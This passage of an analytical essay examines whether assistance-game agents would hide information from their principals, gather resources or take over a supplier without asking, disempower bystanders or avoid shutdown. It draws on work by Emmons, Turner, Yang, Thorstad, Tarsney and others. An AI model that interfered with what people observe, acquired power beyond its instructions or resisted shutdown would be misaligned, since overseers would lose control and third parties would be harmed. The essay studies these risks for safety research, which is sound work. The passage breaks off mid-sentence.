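A person's permission is less reliable when they are poorly informed, and the agent may control some of their information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistants that share the person's goals exactly. They call an action *interference* if it leaves the person with less information than another action that has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find that such an assistant may have reason to interfere in order to pass on what it knows, learn what the person wants or prevent mistakes.

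A person wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and asks an assistant for a list of the available versions. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the computer's other software. If it has no other way to tell the person, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal solution includes interfering in this way with what the person sees. They also prove that an optimal solution without such interference always exists if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell the person everything it knows.

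The shortened list is less of a loss if the person knows how the assistant chooses what to hide, because the person can then tell from the list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without interference always exists if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way, rather than each action separately. A person who does not know the policy cannot make this inference and may believe that the hidden versions do not exist.

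**Learning what the person wants.** Another person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose computers for her. To learn whether she prefers ones with graphics chips, it makes one of the two look like a graphics computer and watches what she picks. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal solution requires either that the assistant interfere in this way or that the person give up some immediate reward to send a signal. Neither is necessary if the two can communicate freely with each other.

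An assistant may withhold information from a person to prevent her from making mistakes. For example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The person is less likely to make a mistake when the difference looks large. With the manual, she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, and her average reward is about 3.86. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and earns about 3.93 on average, so the assistant shows her the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that, however small the person's tendency to make mistakes, there is a game in which the best assistant interferes with what she observes, even though neither side has private information.

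They also simulated a choice among five products, in which the person and the assistant saw different qualities of the products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the average reward. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding some of the person's information. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding the person's information about four of the five products. This effectively made the choice for the person, even though the person still gave the final answer.

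### Permission for what nobody thought to forbid

Suppose the treasurer would object to buying servers on credit but has never said so. The treasurer's veto protects the charity only if the agent thinks an objection is possible. If every reward function the agent considers assigns +10 to the purchase, a penalty of just 0.1 for asking is enough to make the agent buy the servers without asking.

The treasurer must also be able to recognise a bad purchase. If the contract is too technical to follow and the treasurer approves whatever the agent proposes, asking permission makes the charity no safer than if the agent had acted alone. A shortlist that omits cheaper suppliers has a similar effect, because the treasurer cannot choose suppliers the agent has hidden.

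Simple questions make each step easier to judge but can hide where the steps lead. The agent could take control of the food supplier through twenty small purchases of its debt, each of which looks like an ordinary investment. The treasurer might approve all twenty and still be appalled by the takeover. To avoid this, the agent would have to realise that the treasurer might care about control of the supplier, and ask about it before the purchases amounted to a takeover.

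## Would an assistance-game agent gather resources for its principal?

In a simple assistance game, an agent that will learn its goal later has a reason to gather resources that would help it pursue whatever goal it learns. So even an agent that serves only the treasurer might buy up the food supplier's debt. Russell, by contrast, thinks that uncertainty about the goal will make an agent leave alone whatever it has no instructions about.

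### The case for restraint

In *How to make AI that works, for us* (Science Focus), Russell writes that the best strategies for machines in an assistance game include asking permission and acting cautiously when guidance is unclear. In a talk transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he says a system that knew its objective was incomplete would ask before making a drastic change to the atmosphere, just as a house painter asks before taking off the drainpipes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that such a machine will generally be "minimally invasive", to avoid changing things whose value it does not know.

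The agent does not know everything the principal cares about. People have already arranged the world roughly to their liking, so changing something of unknown value is more likely to do harm than good. A large acquisition of resources changes many such things at once, so by this argument the agent should forgo it or ask first.

The argument for leaving things alone depends on the claim that unknown changes tend to be harmful. Say a takeover would alter 20 things, and each change is worth either 1 or −1 to the treasurer. If each has a 60% chance of being harmful, the takeover is worth −4 on average. If harm and benefit are equally likely, the average is zero, however many things the takeover alters.

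The argument for asking needs weaker assumptions than the argument for holding back. If the effects are independent and each is equally likely to be good or bad, letting a rational treasurer decide is worth 0.5 for a takeover that alters 2 things and about 1.8 for one that alters 20, because the total effect of the broader takeover could be much better or much worse. The breadth of an acquisition can therefore give the agent a reason to ask even when it gives no reason to hold back.

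For the claim about harm, Russell cites Shah and colleagues' work on inferring preferences from the state of a room. Their robot still broke a vase that nobody had come near, and the food supplier's independence may be a similar case. The same kind of evidence can also lead an agent to take things. In another of their tests, a toy train needed a steady supply of batteries to keep running. When the robot arrived, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot inferred that the owner wanted the train to run and did not want batteries, although it could hardly tell these two preferences apart from the evidence. It correctly used the last battery. But an agent working for a charity that had grown by absorbing two smaller ones might infer that it should absorb a third, and that inference would be less safe.

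Some gains in power don't disturb many things at once. An agent can open a line of credit, collect passwords or build up cash with little visible change, and be able to do far more the following month.

### An agent that learns its goal later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study what they call a *delayed specification* assistance game. The agent can learn nothing about the true reward function until a random time, when the principal reveals all of it. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who waits where requests are likely, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. Once the agent knows the goal, it should pursue it as well as possible, so the only difficult question is what to do before then.

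The answer depends on a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given state could pursue a goal drawn from a range of possible goals. For a state s and discount factor γ,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is one of the candidate reward functions, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn under it from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step, so an agent that could earn 1 at every later step under every candidate would have a POWER of 1.

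Turner and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 2.7, that the value of what the agent does while it waits is the expected value of

(1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)

Here t is the time when the principal speaks, and R̄ is the average of the candidate rewards. Until time t, the agent cannot adapt its behaviour to the true reward, so only the average matters, as it did for the robot that crossed the lava. Afterwards, it follows the best policy for the reward it has learned. POWER measures how well the agent can expect to do from the state it has reached at time t.

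If the principal is unlikely to speak for a very long time, the agent's best option is to maximise the average reward. At the other extreme, if every state has the same average reward, the agent maximises only POWER. This happens, for example, when it draws its candidate rewards for all states independently from the same distribution. In this game, an agent that knows nothing about what its principal wants therefore still acts while it waits, preparing for any objective the principal might reveal.

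Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the principal has the same probability p of speaking at each step. The agent can then find its best behaviour by planning as if it had the ordinary reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This makes the problem much easier, since planning with a hidden goal is very hard in general and planning with a known reward function is not.

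The formula also shows that a principal who gives guidance more often gives the agent more reason to build up its options. Say that γ is 0.9 and the agent can spend each month either investing or preparing. Investing earns 0.5 a month on average, and the agent can then expect a total of 6 once it knows the goal. Preparing earns nothing in the meantime but raises that total to 9. If the principal has a 5% chance of giving guidance each month, investing scores 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.78 and preparing scores 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the agent invests. At 25%, the scores are 1.88 and 2.25, so it prepares. The two scores are equal when the chance is one in seven.

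Turner and colleagues were trying to explain why agents should avoid side effects. An agent that may need a vase later has a reason not to break it, and they describe this behaviour as "wait and see, keep options open". They used the game to assess attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. But under the theorem, POWER is valuable however the agent gets it, so the agent has a reason to acquire new options as well as preserve old ones.

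### Ten projects

Suppose the charity's board is about to choose one of ten projects, all equally likely. The agent could carry out only two of them with its current resources, but any of the ten if it borrowed heavily and bought the food supplier. It must decide whether to do so just before the board announces its choice, because the offer to buy the supplier will then lapse. The chosen project would start the following month and be worth 1 a month from then on.

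The agent's POWER is 0.2 if it leaves the supplier alone and 1 if it acquires the supplier. Because the benefits start a month later, both values are multiplied by 0.9 in the theorem, which gives 0.18 and 0.90. Acquiring the supplier therefore increases the agent's discounted POWER by 0.72.

If there is also a 5% chance that the treasurer objects to the takeover, which would then do harm C on the same scale, the agent loses 0.05 × C on average. It still acquires the supplier unless C is greater than 0.72 / 0.05 = 14.4. The takeover would have to be more than fourteen times as bad for the treasurer as carrying out the right project would be good.

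Asking the treasurer first makes a large difference. If the treasurer answers truthfully and asking reduces the payoff by only 0.01, the agent can acquire the supplier in the 95% of cases where the treasurer has no objection and leave it alone otherwise. The expected payoff is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.18 − 0.01, or about 0.85.

| Harm if the treasurer objects | Acquire without asking | Leave alone | Ask first |
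|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

An agent that can ask does so whenever the possible harm is greater than about 0.9, while one that cannot ask acquires the supplier without permission at any possible harm up to 14.4. But being able to ask doesn't always leave the agent with fewer resources. If the possible harm is 20, an agent that cannot ask leaves the supplier alone, while one that can ask acquires it 95% of the time. Asking gives the treasurer control over the takeover without reducing the agent's incentive to pursue it.

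The agent also has much less reason to hurry if the offer stays open. It could wait for the board's decision and buy the supplier only if the project required it, which would delay the project by a month. With no risk of an objection, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.83, so buying early gains only 0.07. With the 5% risk, the agent waits if the possible harm exceeds about 2.1, because the board's announcement in this game also reveals whether the treasurer objects. Uncertainty about the goal therefore favours acquiring resources early mainly when an opportunity is about to disappear or when acquiring them takes a long time.

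### What the game leaves out

The principal in this game can affect the world only by speaking. The treasurer cannot spend the charity's money, sign a contract or lock the agent out, so the agent never competes with the treasurer for anything. In the game, a treasurer who has lost every account but can get anything by asking the agent has lost nothing, though a person might well disagree. Russell argues in the Science Focus article that well-designed machines should insist that people keep control of their own well-being. The agent in the game will take people's control into account only if its candidate rewards include a value for it.

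Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot affect when the principal speaks. An agent that could would have an incentive to get an early answer, because its POWER counts at 0.9 of full value if the agent can start using it next month, but at only 0.53 if the agent has to wait five months longer. It might send the treasurer a reminder, or repeated ones.

They give the opposite warning about environments that people share with the agent. The agent might prevent people from correcting it to keep pursuing its present objective, or it might move too far away for them to reach easily. An agent that accepted the game's assumptions would have no reason to block correction, since it needs to learn the goal to use its resources well, but an agent that thought it already knew the goal would. Distance is a problem in either case, because the charity's agent could move money through a chain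 of companies with good intentions and still leave the treasurer unable to see what needed correcting.

Finally, the principal reveals the whole true reward at once. A real board would announce "the new roof" without mentioning suppliers, debts or staff. If the agent took that announcement as the complete reward, it would have no reason to ask about anything else, and it would pursue an incomplete instruction with the resources of a much larger organisation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's prior over possible rewards is also hard to specify.

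### Giving the resources to the principal

One possible safeguard is for the agent to give the principal control of everything it acquires. Russell expects something similar in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which give the person more actions to choose from.

In the delayed-specification game, it doesn't matter whose name is on the account, as long as the agent can use the money once it knows the goal. Tarsney uses a pizza order to show how two parties can hold the same power. If everyone in a group will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. People become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way. An agent that always defers to the treasurer can therefore become more capable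 without reducing the treasurer's power.

Outside the game, ownership matters because the agent may not always defer. A treasurer who is the only signatory can refuse to release the money even if the agent is wrongly convinced that it should be spent. But the agent still has the same reason to acquire things. The treasurer may not want the charity to own the food supplier, and the supplier's owner has lost the business whether the treasurer or the agent controls it.

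### What other people lose

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured such losses in simulated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. In each grid, an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Some assistants learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. Others learned to increase the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly someone's actions influence what happens next, calculated here over three steps. No assistant received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

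The researchers counted a world as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant increased the user's empowerment | Assistant pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
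| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants reduced the bystander's control in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that increased the user's empowerment already accounted for those movements, so it had less reason to stop them.

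The disempowerment figures include some cases where the assistant withheld help, as well as cases where it took control away. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

An agent in a full assistance game could do better if the user cared about the bystander and the agent considered that possibility. Yang and colleagues' assistants did not consider it, so their results are evidence about what happens when an agent serves one person and ignores the possibility that this person cares about anyone else. Assistants that increased the user's empowerment harmed the bystander less often once they could move any box, so more ability did not always make the harm worse.

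The researchers also tried rewarding assistants for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

A *multi-principal assistance game* extends this idea to an agent that serves several people with different preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) mainly consider an agent that maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. If the charity's agent counted the supplier's owner as a principal, it would reject a takeover in which the charity gained 10 and the owner lost 12. It would go ahead if the owner lost only 8, because it counts the owner's losses but still gives the owner no right to refuse.

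The agent must also find out what each person wants, and people who share an agent may have reason to mislead it. Suppose three charities share a warehouse, and an agent decides how much space to give to food by averaging the amounts they demonstrate. Two of them demonstrate 2 and 3 units. If the third wants 5, it can demonstrate 10, which brings the average to 5. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly compute the best exaggeration against a common type of learning algorithm.

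No choice of algorithm removes this problem in general. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that any method that always makes honesty each person's best strategy must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds, those that allow only two possible outcomes and those that let a single person choose. Fickinger and colleagues get around this by having the agent learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. If those consequences matter enough compared with what the agent will do later, exaggerating is no longer worthwhile. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from one third to one ninth when each person's own choice matters to them as much as the agent's does. The supplier's owner might exaggerate to the agent how much the business is worth, but would be less likely to turn down a good real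 offer for it.

Many buyers may not want an agent that serves everyone equally. In the Science Focus article, Russell imagines a woman who comes home hungry and asks her altruistic robot for dinner. The robot tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Developers who want to sell assistants therefore have a reason to make them serve the user first. That would put outsiders in much the same position as Yang and colleagues' bystander.

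### How much do these results predict?

The argument about POWER is part of the wider debate about instrumental convergence. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. "Most" here means that reassigning any reward function's values among the states in every possible way produces at least as many functions that favour the choice with more options as functions that favour the one with fewer. Turner concludes that agents with misspecified objectives would compete with people for limited resources.

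Thorstad objects that we can learn little from these reassignments about what any particular agent will do. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road and abhors robbing her would rob her if those two values were swapped, but that doesn't make the person likely to rob her. Similarly, an agent whose values favour shutdown will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would favour staying on.

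This objection is strong against predictions about agents in general, but weaker against the delayed-specification game, where the possible goals are part of the agent's own beliefs. The agent prepares for both the new roof and school meals because it thinks the board might choose either, and it would do so even if nobody could have built it with different values.

Thorstad also questions whether counting options is a good guide to what agents value. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, which an agent can enter but never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions would favour going there. Either designers could neutralise power-seeking agents by offering them Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor measure of what an agent has to gain.

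POWER avoids this difficulty if the agent has a sensible prior. When every plausible reward function treats all ways of counting sheep alike, having a thousand ways adds no more POWER than having one. But the result then depends on the prior, so whether the charity's agent gains anything by acquiring a supplier depends on which projects it thinks the board might want.

As a further objection, Thorstad points out that an agent can improve its ability to reach its goals, such as saving whales or drinking green tea, without disempowering humanity. In the charity example, the agent has no reason to acquire more power once all ten projects are within reach. The theorem thus gives it a reason to gather only as much as its plausible goals require. That isn't very much for school meals and a roof, but it could be a great deal if the agent thought the board might decide to end hunger in the whole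 country.

Tarsney defends a limited form of instrumental convergence. If one position gives an agent every option another position does, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the first. But most real choices involve gaining some options and losing others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will prefer.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

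| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to prevent the one bad outcome, but if only one outcome would satisfy it, it wants to bring that outcome about. An agent in an assistance game has a prior over what its principal wants, so it can rank a position that lets it block outcomes against one that lets it promote them. An observer who does not know that prior cannot predict which position the agent will choose. For example, if the agent thinks its principal, a treasurer, would be content with almost any project but dreads a scandal, it may value a veto over risky contracts more than the money to expand.

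Tarsney's result predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost complete control over events, because such control would help with nearly every goal. It predicts less in a world with many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and closes off other options. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, adds that disempowering people could itself reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

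An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should consider this no more likely than an intrinsic liking for it. But the designer of an assistance-game agent can build in the belief that people usually resent takeovers they did not ask for. If the charity's agent put the chance of an objection at 50% instead of 5%, and still could not ask, it would leave the supplier alone whenever the possible harm exceeded 1.44 instead of 14.4.

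## Does gaining power count as a new situation for reward inference?

A designer can penalize takeovers only after thinking of them. Inverse reward design might avoid this problem if gaining power took the charity's agent outside the situations the treasurer had in mind. The agent would then be uncertain how to value gaining power, and worst-case planning would hold it back, as it kept the robot off the lava. Whether gaining power would have this effect depends on what makes a situation new.

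In inverse reward design (IRD), a feature is new if its amount did not vary among the behaviours the designer might have produced in training, which leaves its weight undetermined. The same idea applies to whole plans. Training shows the agent how the designer values *differences* between behaviours, such as two more grass cells for two fewer steps. A plan is familiar if its difference from the reference point is a sum of such differences, scaled up or down. Four more grass cells for four fewer steps is familiar, while crossing lava is not. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that risk-averse planning in effect checks whether the trade-offs in a new environment resemble those in training.

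Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not apply this test to power or budgets, but their formulas imply an answer. It depends on whether the agent gains control of a new kind of thing, gets far more of a familiar thing, or reaches a position that looks the same but lets it do more.

### A new kind of thing

Suppose a donor leaves the charity a small power station, and the agent can take it over or let the donor's estate sell it. None of the plans the treasurer had in mind involved power stations. If the agent has a feature that counts them and considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for it, the instruction doesn't rule out any of those weights. A worst-case planner therefore assumes −10 and avoids the power station as it would lava, unless running it would add more than 10 in reward from features whose weights are known.

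This caution requires the right features. If the agent classed the power station as an "investment", it would value it like an index fund, much as the classifier in Lavaland led robots to lava by labelling it as the target. The caution also requires suitable candidate rewards. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), which studies agents in situations where they have never had feedback, notes that robust planning's ability to produce cautious behaviour depends critically on the distribution of the agent's uncertainty. If the lowest weight the charity's agent considered for power stations were 0, it would take one whenever it offered any gain, even if it planned for the worst case.

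The agent is wary of the power station because it is unfamiliar, not because it brings power. It would be just as wary of the charity's first vending machine. If the treasurer had instead tested rewards on plans with up to two power stations and clearly preferred two, the agent would infer a positive weight on power stations and would not hesitate to acquire a hundred.

### Far more of a familiar thing

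Suppose the plans in training led to budgets between $1,000 and $10,000, and the agent has inferred that the weight on money is between 0.9 and 1.1 per thousand dollars. After deployment, it finds a way to raise the budget to $1 billion.

| Budget | Reward if the weight is 0.9 | Reward if the weight is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |

Even in the worst case, the larger budget is worth 900,000, so a worst-case planner takes it. The gap between the best and worst cases has grown from 2 to 200,000, but more money is better under every candidate.

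The prospect of so much money also outweighs the agent's caution about unfamiliar things. If each unfamiliar thing has a worst-case weight of −10, the agent would accept nearly 90,000 of them to get the money. Getting a billion dollars for the charity also leaves other people with a billion dollars less to use.

A planner that subtracts the variance from the average reward, like the one Liampas tested, would stop sooner. If weights of 0.9 and 1.1 are equally likely, a budget of b has an average reward of b and a variance of 0.01b². The planner's score, b − 0.01b², is highest at a budget of 50. But dividing every reward by 1,000 would move this peak to 50,000 without changing what anyone prefers. The stopping point depends on the units of reward, so it doesn't show how much money the treasurer would want the agent to control.

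The worst-case planner takes the billion dollars because every candidate reward is linear, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list their use of linear rewards as a key limitation. Suppose the agent instead considers these three candidates, which are identical for budgets up to 10.

| Candidate reward | Budget of 10 | Budget of 11 | Budget of 1,000,000 |
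|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 10 | 11 | 1,000,000 |
| Levels off above 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls above 10 | 10 | 9 | −999,980 |

The candidates agree about every budget in training, so the instruction gives no evidence about which is true. The worst case for a budget of a million is now −999,980, so the agent keeps the budget at 10. Without the falling candidate, the worst case would be 10 for both budgets, and the agent would have no reason to take the extra money.

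If all three candidates were equally likely, their average would be 10 at any budget above 10, so an agent that maximises expected reward would be indifferent among those budgets. If it thought the rising candidate even slightly more likely than the falling one, it would pursue the billion dollars.

The wider set of candidates reverses the worst-case planner's decision even though the evidence is the same. It also makes the agent refuse a budget of 11, although the treasurer asked it to grow the fund. To allow ordinary growth, the designer would have to specify how far beyond the training range the reward might begin to fall, which is close to writing down the limit the agent was supposed to infer.

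At the other extreme, an agent could treat every state it has not visited as completely unknown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that uses a similar assumption. Krakovna and Kramár suppose that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurring states makes shutdown no longer the best choice, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. When there are many recurring states, only a small share of the possible reward functions favour shutdown.

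An agent that pursued one of these functions would therefore probably avoid shutdown. If it instead kept all of them as candidates and planned for the worst case, it would tend to fall back on its reference point. So the same uncertainty can make an agent bold or cautious, depending on how the agent uses it.

Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because AI systems learn features that carry over to new cases. For instance, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. This is a good objection to assuming that training has no bearing on how an agent values new states. But an agent that extends "stealing is bad" to a new kind of snake may just as readily extend "more money is better" to a new amount of money.

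### The same appearance, more possibilities

Features usually describe what is present in a state, while POWER depends on what the agent can do from there. Suppose the charity's board passes a resolution that lets the agent sign contracts without a second signature. The charity's money, staff and suppliers stay the same. If the agent's features cover only these, the states before and after the vote have the same reward under every candidate, so a worst-case planner has no reason to avoid the second state. Yet the agent's POWER might have risen from 0.2 to 1, as it did when the agent became able to carry out all ten of the board's possible projects.

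More detailed observations would not necessarily help. In Lavaland, a robot could avoid lava without a concept of it because lava produced different readings from grass and dirt. But a password that opens every account may look just like one that opens a single account.

The agent might become cautious again when it uses its new authority. For example, it would hesitate before signing a contract for a power station, because that feature is unfamiliar. But this protects the treasurer only from unfamiliar uses of that authority. The agent could still spend the whole reserve fund on more of a familiar investment, and the second signature that might have stopped it would no longer be required.

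A designer could add a feature for power itself, such as the number of contracts the agent can sign. The feature's weight would stay undetermined if this number had not varied in training. Otherwise, the agent might learn that more signing power is good, as it did with money.

In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell contrasted IRD with methods based on how an action changes what is possible afterwards. Such a method would avoid lava if crossing it cut off later options, but not merely because the designer had forgotten to say whether lava was good or bad. IRD detects that omission but can miss a change in what is possible.

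### Growth in small steps

An agent can also become very powerful without making a large change. A budget that grows by 10% a month goes from 10 to 1,000,000 in 121 months. Suppose the agent treats a budget as unfamiliar if it is more than 20% above the largest it has seen. If only budgets from training count as seen, the agent becomes cautious in the second month, when the budget passes 12. But if every budget the agent reaches also counts as seen, no budget is ever unfamiliar, because each is only 10% above the last.

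Basic IRD keeps its training environment fixed, so what counts as familiar does not drift in this way. It could drift if the agent kept learning during deployment and took each month without a complaint as evidence that the treasurer was content. That inference would be reasonable when the budget rose from 10 to 11. After ten years, however, the treasurer would have accepted 121 small increases without ever considering whether a small charity's agent should control a billion dollars.

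*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines novelty differently, in terms of events. Its agent can ask a mentor to choose an action. The agent compares a pessimistic estimate of what it can achieve with an estimate of what the mentor would achieve, and defers to the mentor if the second estimate is higher by a random margin. For any event in a suitable class, the designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it is extremely unlikely ever to cause that event if it has never happened before.

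"The agent controls a billion dollars" could be such an event. The guarantee would then apply however the agent reached that point, even through many small steps, because the last step would still cause something that had never happened. The event could also be one that might leave no visible trace, such as "the agent can sign any contract alone". These applications follow from the general theorem, which is not specifically about power.

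But growing the fund means repeatedly reaching a balance it has never had before. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing any of these events would need the mentor to take every such step. The guarantee also ends once an event has happened, even if the mentor caused it. For example, once the mentor has bought a supplier, the guarantee no longer stops the agent from buying one, unless the designer defined the event more narrowly.

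### Reserves as insurance

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent that is unsure of its reward but can learn more about it. The agent has to balance earning reward now, learning about the true reward and preserving its ability to pursue any of the possible rewards later. Money helps preserve that ability, which gives the agent a reason to build up reserves. Worst-case planning can strengthen this reason, as the following calculation shows.

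Suppose the fund holds 10, and next year the treasurer will choose between school meals, which cost 10, and a new roof, which costs 30. Completing the chosen project gives a reward of 10, and failing to complete it gives 0. The agent can borrow 20 now to have enough money for either project, but the interest reduces the reward by 1.

| Plan | Treasurer wants meals | Treasurer wants a roof | Worst case |
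|---|---|---|---|
| Do not borrow | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrow | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A worst-case planner borrows even if a roof is very unlikely, as long as its sample includes one. An agent that maximises expected reward borrows only if the probability of a roof is above 10%. If the sample also included a flood relief project that required 500, the worst-case planner might try to borrow enough for that too. A rule meant to make the agent careful would then make it gather more resources, because running short is also a bad outcome.

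Whether pessimism leads the agent to hoard money depends on the reference point and the candidate rewards the designer chooses. In the table, a failed project is equally bad under both candidates. If the designer instead sets the reward for not borrowing to zero under both, borrowing is worth −1 when the treasurer wants meals and 9 when they want a roof. Its worst case is then −1, so the agent does not borrow. Adding a candidate with a large enough penalty for debt could also prevent the borrowing in the original table.

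### When familiar concepts come apart

Work on *concept extrapolation* suggests a reason to include something like the candidate reward that falls above a budget of 10, which may otherwise seem arbitrary. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extend it safely to a more general one. It is meant to solve *model splintering*, in which features or concepts shift as the world changes.

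At the charity, a larger fund has always meant more school meals and greater security, and the treasurer has always been able to check every bank statement. If the fund grew to a billion dollars, nobody could check all the statements. A reward for money and a reward for money that the treasurer can oversee would be equal for every budget in training but could differ sharply for larger ones.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests treating an increase in an agent's capability as a change in its model of the world, after which the agent should reconsider what its reward means. For example, an AI might earn reward for images labelled "happy", all of which show smiling people and have the word "happy" written on them. If the AI becomes able to change the writing, the word and the smile may no longer appear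 together. It then has to consider both as possible meanings of its reward.

An agent also has to discover which features can vary independently. Armstrong describes images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. In training, both digits are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, but an algorithm could use any curve in either digit to tell the images apart. Unlabelled images that combine a zero with a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. Similarly, an agent that had only seen well-supervised funds might need other examples to distinguish a fund's size from the treasurer's ability to oversee it.

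*Reward splintering for AI design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, comes close to treating a gain in power as a new situation in itself. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI, but once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, the law depends on what the AI does. The post recommends extra caution about such changes. In IRD's terms, a law that did not vary in training would have an undetermined weight, like the weight on lava, though the agent would still need a feature that represented the law.

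The post also proposes a way to measure how far candidate rewards have diverged. Each candidate r has a weight f(r), which is larger when r fits the examples well and is simple to express. If m(r) is the highest expected reward the agent could achieve by pursuing r alone, the measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term is the weighted average of what the agent could earn by pursuing each candidate separately. The second is the most it could earn by pursuing their weighted mixture.

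Suppose the three budget candidates each have a weight of one third. When the agent can only reach budgets up to 10, both terms are 10 and the measure is zero. Once it can reach a million, the first term becomes (1,000,000 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 333,340. The second is still 10, so the measure is 333,330. The measure rises as soon as the agent can reach the larger budget, even if it has not yet acted. It can therefore detect a change in what is possible, unlike a feature that records only what is present.

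The measure still cannot detect a disagreement that the candidates do not contain. If the only candidates put weights of 0.9 and 1.1 on money, the same plan is best for both, and the measure stays at zero whatever the budget. A preference for simple rewards could make this problem worse. The post reduces the weight given to a candidate exponentially as its complexity rises, so if adding a turning point at 10 increased complexity by 3, that candidate would get only about one twentieth of the weight given to a straight line.

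Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or fail. Toy examples of both are easy to construct. In some, the agent can't solve the problem because there are too many possible extrapolations and the consequences of choosing badly are too severe. Armstrong thinks that experiments, more than theory, will have to show how hard the problem is in practice.

### Evidence in the world as people left it

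An agent may be able to learn that people would object to a takeover without having seen one in training. Shah and colleagues look for evidence of people's preferences in how they have left the world. Their algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, searches for a reward that would explain how the world reached the state in which the robot finds it.

For a candidate reward with parameters θ, the algorithm considers the sequences of actions that an approximately rational person might have taken. It then adds up the probabilities of all those that end in the observed state s₀:

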